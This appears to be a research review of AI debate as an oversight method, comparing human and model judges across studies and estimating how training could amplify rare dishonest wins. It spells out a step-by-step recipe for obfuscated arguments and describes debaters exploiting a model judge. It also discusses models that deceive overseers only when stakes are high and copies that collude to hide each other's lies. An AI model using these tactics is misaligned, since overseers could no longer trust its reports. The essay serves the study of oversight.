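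Researchers who ran these experiments with people had warned that debaters with enough practice might find tricks the volunteers had missed, and the models did find some. But those tricks were aimed at a model judge. A human judge would hardly be persuaded by a solution that includes the sentence "The judge is convinced." A debater trained against human judges would look for human weaknesses instead, and these experiments can't show how many it would find.

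### Judges who can see the whole problem

In 2022, arguments didn't help human judges who could see the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a similar limit in 2024 with weaker models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their finding that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate offered little over letting the judge answer directly. Debate could also lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

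Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge, without doing any training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. Their baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends an answer it chose.

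The researchers tried five pairs of models, and debate helped in three. They scored each judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect answers. With their main instructions, the gains were 14 points for a pair of Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. The other two pairs showed no measurable change. Most of the benefit came from judges catching wrong answers they would otherwise have endorsed.

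In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judge also checked less after reading a critique, and summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony. These judges resemble the hurried crowd workers of 2022.

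*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a mathematics task and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The two accounts are not easy to reconcile. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and still benefited from debate, while a judge that could solve 59% of the programming problems did not. Capability would have to mean something other than the ability to solve the task, and there are too few pairs to determine what.

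### People and models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, directly compared human and AI judges. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden text to quote, so their information advantage over the judge came from the model's own knowledge.

The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion, with ten narrower questions about each. A participant first said which of two general statements was true, such as "supersonic aircraft exist" or "nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft". The narrower question might then be whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only paid for exploratory research and gave up. The participant chose an answer, rated their confidence, read three short turns from each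 debater, and chose again.

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 participants. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 (41.3%) had the right answer, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one, an imbalance that chance alone would rarely produce.

Debate therefore moved these people in the right direction but didn't make them reliable. Tossing coins would give a result at least as far from half as 53 out of 92 about one time in six. The participants began below half, partly because the wrong statements were designed to be plausible, and much of the improvement only brought them up to half.

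In consultancy, 41 of 80 people were right before they talked to the model and 39 were right afterwards. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after a debate. An adviser who makes people more confident but no more accurate is a bad basis for oversight, and the experiments with human stand-ins had led researchers to expect this result.

The comparison between the two formats is less certain than either result. Final accuracy differed by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The changes in accuracy differed more clearly, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

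A separate group of 89 read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the plausible range for this group's accuracy is 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

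Combining judges' separate verdicts improved accuracy more than letting judges discuss the debate. The researchers grouped the verdicts into panels of three and took a majority vote in each. Across 72 panels, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. In another experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose again.

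### What the model judges already knew

The same debates had mixed effects on models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the debates, for people and for models that judged without special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
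| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

The work's title correctly describes the finding about corrections, but readers could mistake it for a claim about accuracy. After the debate, every large model on the list was right far more often than people were. The models had probably seen the facts in their training data, so they started with few mistakes for debate to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones. Debate is meant for an overseer that doesn't know the answer, unlike a judge that is right 92% of the time before the debate starts.

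Carro and colleagues tried to simulate ignorance in models by instructing them to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, a gain fairly close to the human one. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, because the debates pushed it towards whichever belief it had been given. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Among people who actually held the false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although the group was too small for the change to be significant after correction for the number of tests.

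A model instructed to believe that supersonic aircraft never existed is a doubtful substitute for a person who actually believes it. The model has the correct information and is only role-playing. Its instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so its verdict may mostly reflect how it weighs the two instructions against each other, as the researchers acknowledge.

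Panels of identical models added little independent judgment. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy in the minority gave way more often when it had been right (25.8%) than when it had been wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, the minority gave way more often when it had been wrong.

### Judges with a persona

A year earlier, models had looked like the better judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies in which GPT-4o played the experts.

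People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2%, and 60.0% of the time after a consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views, but under five points and not statistically significant for sceptics. This experiment comes closer than the reading experiments to testing debate on people who have already made up their minds.

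The researchers then gave the judge's role to GPT-4o. Without further instructions, it was right 69.8% of the time, the same as people. With a persona that matched one of the human participants in age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. The debaters knew the persona in that version, but hiding it from them lowered the judge's accuracy only to 77.3%.

It may seem odd that models with assigned beliefs beat people in 2025 and ended up close to them in 2026. The designs differ in several ways that matter:

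- The persona was only loosely connected to the answer. Someone who doubts vaccines may still be right about masks, so the model could use what it knew. Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs that pointed directly to one of the two answers, and their judges followed them 87% of the time before the debate began.
- The COVID-19 debaters had scientific sources to cite, and their human judges could ask questions between rounds. In 2026 people read a finished transcript.
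- Each person in 2025 judged several debates on a familiar subject and started at 63%. Each person in 2026 judged one, on an unfamiliar subject, and the group started at 41%.
- GPT-4o was both debater and judge in the persona experiment, so there was no gap in ability between them. Carro and colleagues used debaters that outperformed their judges on general tests.

None of this explains why giving the same model a persona raised its accuracy by nearly nine points. Prior knowledge can't be the reason, because the model had the same knowledge without one.

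The persona also didn't make the model a good copy of the person. After a debate, the persona judge gave the same verdict as its human counterpart 66.1% of the time. Two unrelated judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims by chance. The plain model, with no persona, agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%. Rahman and colleagues see promise in persona judges as overseers, and the judges' accuracy supports that for claims of this kind, but there is little reason to use them as substitutes for particular people in an experiment.

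### Predictions and outcomes

The table sets expectations that came from the human experiments, or from the people who ran them, beside the later findings.

| Expectation | Later finding | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge can't see the text, debate beats consultancy by about ten points | Khan and colleagues found the same gap with model debaters and human judges | Yes, for the most part. The questions came from the same collection, though the rounds and word limits differed |
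| More skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate | Khan and colleagues found both effects | Partly. The skill came from choosing among drafts, and models did the judging |
| Arguments don't help a judge who can see the material | Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped in three of five pairs of models | Only loosely. Code and puzzles allow checks that a story doesn't |
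| An extra round would prevent some wrong verdicts | Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, and Kenton and colleagues found one only for a weakened judge | Only loosely. The human judges chose when to stop and could ask questions |
| Debaters under more pressure may find tricks that volunteers missed | Kenton and colleagues saw critics win on almost every problem until a word limit stopped them | Not for human judges. The tricks exploited a model's weaknesses |
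| Skilled human debaters come close to the strongest available | Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions | Partly. Persuasion is not the same as defending a falsehood against an informed opponent |
| Debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs | Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues found gains for people, and mixed results for models told what to believe | Yes for people. A model's assigned belief is too different from a real one |
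| Models will produce long false arguments whose flaw nobody can find | Kenton and colleagues trained on problems with a definite final answer and kept critiques short | No. This set-up gave such arguments little room to appear |

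## How people differ from models, and which conclusions survive

Some, but not all, findings from human experiments held up when models took over the roles. A person who plays a model differs from it in memory, knowledge, practice and motive. Some of these differences make oversight look safer than it is and others make it look less safe, so each needs a separate check.

### Copies and fresh starts

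Amplification trees and cross-examination both rely on helpers or debaters who can start afresh. Because people can't do this, human experiments put both schemes at a disadvantage. If a tree fails because the organisers ran out of people who hadn't seen the rest of it, that is little evidence that a tree of model calls would fail.

The games that stand in for copying can also make a scheme look better than it is. Barnes and colleagues accepted relying on good faith when they already believed a rule would give models the right incentives and only needed a version people could play. Such a game can test whether a judge understands the resulting transcript, but not whether cross-examination restrains a liar, because the players have agreed to act in good faith.

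People also make different mistakes from one another, while copies of a model may all make the same ones. If three people each judge a step correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Three copies with the same accuracy that all err on the same steps are still right 80% of the time. Ought combined several people's verdicts on each step of an argument, so its results may overstate what the same number of identical models would achieve. Carro and colleagues found that panels of identical models added little independent judgment.

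### What both debaters know

According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the two sides of an AI debate are usually the same underlying system. When two physicists debate, the honest one may lose because the liar has thought of something she hasn't. An honest debater that was a copy of the liar would probably have thought of it too, so losses of this kind make debate look worse than it would be with models.

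Two copies of a model are also likely to misunderstand the same things, and when they do, neither will point out the mistake to the judge. If a student misreads a scene in a story, the opponent has read it separately and will probably notice. Most experiments hide the problem of shared mistakes because the organisers use an answer key to give one debater the right answer to defend. Without a key, both copies might start from the same wrong answer.

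### A liar who can practise

Suppose experimenters run 50 independent debates and the dishonest side never wins. If dishonest debaters of this kind win at a rate p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^50. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

Even a perfect record is therefore consistent with the liar winning up to about 5.8% of the time. This bound applies to further debates with similar questions, similar judges, and debaters recruited and trained in the same way.

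Now suppose the true rate is 2%, well within the bound. There is a 36% chance that 50 debates will include no dishonest win at all. But if a debater can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of winning, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

A model in training can make far more than 100 attempts, and each win makes it more likely to repeat what it did. An argument it once produced in one debate out of 50 can become its usual argument. The 5.8% bound describes the average liar in the experiment, but training pushes a model to lie in the most successful way it has found, every time.

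More volunteers would not solve this. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, experimenters would need about 3,000 debates without a dishonest win. A member of the New York University team gave a figure of two hours per debate, which makes 6,000 hours of work. Even then, an argument that appears once in a thousand attempts would turn up often during a long training run. In any case, human liars win far more often than one time in a thousand, with 24 wins in 154 debates in New York.

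When dishonest debaters win only rarely, why they win matters as much as how often. An argument that won because the judge was tired will probably fail next time, so a model can learn little from it in training, but one that exploits a lasting weakness in how people judge will keep working. Experimenters could tell these cases apart by showing each successful lie to new judges, along with the best reply honest debaters can write after seeing it. They would probably learn more from this than from another 50 debates between new pairs.

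Training also depends on the judge in a way that human debaters can't reproduce. In most theoretical work, the debaters already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead studies debaters who must learn the right answers from the verdicts. In each round they propose an answer, argue about it and hear the verdict, but never see the true answer.

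Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can lead debaters to make many more mistakes. They construct problems in which debaters with a perfect judge can keep to at most d mistakes, however many rounds they play. If k of the verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, a learner given k wrong labels can keep its mistakes to slightly more than k in the long run. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, the debaters could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, while the ordinary learner would make a little over 100 with as many wrong labels.

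These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show how common they are. But they mean that a model trained on the verdicts of judges who are right 99% of the time won't necessarily be right 99% of the time. Experiments with human debaters can't reveal this problem, because the debaters don't learn the answers from the judge.

### Three kinds of expertise gap

Hiding a text from the judge creates the easiest kind of knowledge gap to close, because a debater only has to quote the right passage. Success with stories therefore makes debate look more effective than it would be on questions that no short quotation can settle.

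Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate was designed to check step-by-step reasoning, but Lechner and colleagues expect AI's advantage to lie more in generalising from data. They argue that no computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest cases of certain mathematical problems efficiently. When a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

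A physicist may be a better stand-in for future AI than a student who has read a story. That would weaken the case for debate, since its most encouraging human results come from experiments with stories and its most discouraging ones from experiments with physics. Even experiments with physicists may make the problem look too easy. A physicist learned her subject from books and teachers who had words for its concepts, and could in principle teach it to the judge, while a model may rely on patterns that nobody has named.

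No volunteer can imitate a system that reasons far better than any person, but experimenters can make the judge weaker instead. OpenAI, for example, allowed judges only ten minutes with the transcript. However, a hurried judge could follow the argument with another hour, while a judge faced with a much better reasoner might never follow it. Success with time-limited judges therefore doesn't show that people can supervise a system whose arguments they can't follow.

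### An expert who is usually right

The consultants in the New York University experiment defended the wrong answer half the time, but Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained on human ratings might be right more often. That would considerably change the comparison between consultancy and debate.

Honest consultants in that experiment convinced the judge about 88% of the time, and judges resisted dishonest ones 60% of the time. If these figures stayed the same whatever share h of the consultants was honest, the judges' accuracy would be

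0.88h + 0.60(1 − h) = 0.60 + 0.28h.

Judges' observed accuracy was 74% with half of the consultants honest. It would be 81% with three quarters honest, and would exceed the 84% that judges achieved in debate if more than about 86% were honest.

The figures wouldn't stay the same, because people trust an adviser who is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this trust affects people who oversee a real model. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had recorded the model's direct answer to each question beforehand and chose the questions so that exactly three of the four answers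 were right.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by always accepting its direct answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. This made them less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate when its direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant.

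Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2024 with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer but lowered accuracy when it was right. An average can hide both effects, so experimenters need to report accuracy separately for cases where the expert is right and cases where it is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues then gave people more time and access to the web. They asked 106 freelancers to judge 48 answers written by GPT-4, three quarters of which were right, and to spend about 20 minutes researching each question. Half the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, about as often as GPT-4. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so better suggestions might have made a difference.

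Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, whether or not that claim supported the conclusion. This would be confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

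Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people do better without the model's answer, but the answer clearly didn't improve scores by much.

The New York judges could resist this bias much more easily because they began almost exactly undecided and had no reason to expect either side to be right. Future overseers will often know or guess the model's answer before they begin. Someone judging whether a powerful model is truthfully reporting its intentions may lean towards believing it because it is right about so much else. Results from undecided judges therefore probably overstate how well people will catch the occasional error of a system they trust.

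Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People could then do better than they or the model would alone without evaluating any arguments, but the benefit would shrink as models learned what the people knew.

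The message counts don't prove this, because people presumably ask more about questions they find difficult and would get more of those wrong whatever their strategy. The pattern also didn't appear on the questions about stories. But the reanalysis gives a plausible explanation of the 2022 result, and if that explanation is right, the result is much less encouraging about more capable models.

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues have since reported such gains, but with models as judges.

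### Playing a liar

A student who defends a false answer in an experiment is only playing a role until the session ends. Students may therefore give up on a lie that an AI system with more at stake would keep refining, so their failures to mislead the judge could make debate look safer than it is.

A model with a goal of its own could also choose when to deceive. It might argue honestly in every test and mislead its overseer only once, when the decision matters most. Two copies with the same goal might prefer the same false verdict, so neither would expose the other. An experiment that assigns one person to lie can estimate what happens if a debater tries to deceive an opponent who wants to win, but not how often a model would try or whether its copy would object.

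The good faith of human players can also make rules work that might fail with real opponents. Lechner and colleagues give examples in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, but debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Players who tell each other their plans in advance, as some of OpenAI's did, are partly cooperating.

A model can also mislead without lying. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth beyond what people say is the best answer. A human liar may slip because they have to keep the true story separate from the invented one, a difficulty that a model doesn't have if it consistently believes something false.

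Participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues often relied on such slips. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer even though the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, combined its answers to different questions, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

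Tells, or unintended clues to the right answer, are a more obvious difference, and hiding how long a human debater takes to write removes only some of them. Models have tells too. For example, GPT-4 revealed the right answer while summarising a story. Replacing people with a present-day model therefore removes the false reassurance that comes from human tells, but the model's own tells may also give false reassurance.

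### What small samples hide

Human debates are expensive. If judges are really right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, experimenters would need about 250 trials of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gives them roughly an even chance. In an experiment of that size, the observed difference must be at least about ten points to be significant. Significant results will therefore exaggerate the difference on average, unless the true one is considerably larger than ten points.

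Cost also limits who can judge. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions to train an advanced system. The New York experiment had 19 participants, who learned the right answer after every debate and could adjust how they judged. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback to get as close as possible to the best play people can achieve. A large workforce judging questions with no known answers wouldn't get that feedback, and would probably do worse.

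Poor results with untrained or hurried judges, however, may make oversight look less effective than it could be. Irving and Askell describe their aim as engineering rather than science. Someone who wants reliable verdicts can train the judges and dismiss those who remain unreliable, whereas a psychologist studying everyday behavior shouldn't change it.

### Do failures carry over better than successes?

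Irving and Askell expected to trust failures more than successes. As a general rule, this doesn't account for the fact that either debater can be the weak one.

When the dishonest debater wins, a better honest debater might not have lost. The honest debater missed something in nearly half of the failed New York debates, and Barnes later wondered whether the honest side in the physics debates had used the wrong tactics. When the honest debater wins, the dishonest one may have been inexperienced or half-hearted. Either result is weak evidence about debate unless the losing side was about as strong as it could be.

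A dishonest win in a single debate is no more conclusive than an honest win. Debate fails on a question if some lie beats every honest reply, and works if every lie has an honest reply that beats it. A single debate tests only one lie against one reply, so it can't establish either condition.

A suspected failure of debate is much easier to test than a suspected success. Experimenters can keep the winning lie and invite one honest debater after another to answer it, giving each as much time and help as they want. If twenty good physicists all fail to convince the judge, the problem probably isn't that one debater was weak. To test a suspected success, experimenters have to search for lies that nobody has thought of yet.

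A failure deserves more trust than a success only if the losing side had a proper chance to avoid it, so the failures in the human experiments differ a great deal in value. OpenAI's team kept changing the rules to help the honest side, and obfuscated arguments remained a problem, although the team never systematically tested whether outside experts could find the flaws. Ought never gave its relay players the longer turns that might have helped them succeed.

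Conclusions about the judge's failures carry over most easily to the intended system, because it has a human judge too. Irving and Askell write, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." If trained, attentive people still believe a lie after reading the best available reply, they will probably believe it when a model writes the same words.

### Mechanisms and numbers

An accuracy rate depends on the participants, the questions and the time limits. An explanation of how a debate goes wrong usually depends on fewer conditions, and researchers can check, step by step, whether a model would do the same.

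Obfuscated arguments largely pass this check. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support a false answer if it is false itself.
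3. Argue that the subclaim is true and implies your answer.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and continue.

A liar who follows this procedure from a false answer has about an even chance at each step of reaching a true claim, which is easy to defend. The chance that ten steps produce only false claims is about one in a thousand. Even then, the liar has ten false assumptions to build on, which should make almost anything easy to defend.

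The dishonest debater can follow this procedure without knowing which subclaims are true. The procedure doesn't depend on being human, so a model could follow it or discover it in training. The human experiments can't show how often it would work, or whether a better honest debater could defeat it, but they give a specific reason to expect problems in debates between models.

The single-pixel game provides the best counterexample to trusting mechanisms over numbers. Demanding rapid answers in that game exposes human liars because they are slow to invent details. We understand this mechanism clearly, but the tactic would still be useless against a model that invents details quickly.

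Unlike the slow-liar mechanism, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy did carry over from student debaters to models. Khan and colleagues found the same advantage using GPT-4-Turbo, though the exact match is partly luck, given how imprecise the student result was.

A mechanism is more likely to carry over from human experiments to models if it depends on what each player knows, what the rules reward or how the judge thinks. One that depends on a debater's speed, memory or discomfort with lying probably won't carry over, even if researchers understand it.

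### Which claims can human experiments support?

The table applies these distinctions to the main kinds of claim. It assumes a well-run experiment, which many of the existing ones were not.

| Subject | Claim | Possible support | What the support depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | People can use expert arguments to answer a certain kind of question | Strong | The judges and questions resemble those in real use |
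| Judges | People will catch the rare errors of an AI they trust | Weak if the expert is wrong half the time | The judges know that the expert is usually right, and the experimenters report the wrong cases separately |
| Rules | One debate format is better than another | Moderate | The advantage doesn't come from tells, slow liars or human memory |
| Rules | Questioning saved copies restrains a liar | Weak | People can only imitate copying, often by agreeing to play fair |
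| Rules | Splitting up a task works, or fails, with copies of a model | Moderate for success, weak for failure | A success doesn't come from the workers' independent errors, and a failure doesn't come from small trees or short working times |
| Failure mechanisms | A certain kind of argument can defeat the judge | Moderate to strong | Strong honest debaters have repeatedly tried to answer the same argument |
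| Accuracy rates | Judges will be right a certain percentage of the time with AI debaters | Weak | The percentage changes with the debaters, the questions and the expertise gap |
| Trained models | A debater trained to win won't find a lie that beats the judge | Very weak | Volunteers cover only a tiny part of what training can search |
| Trained models | A model trained on the verdicts will be as accurate as the judges | None | Human debaters don't learn the answers from the verdicts |
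| Deceptive models | A model with its own goals will choose to argue honestly | None | A person's assigned role reveals nothing about what a model wants |
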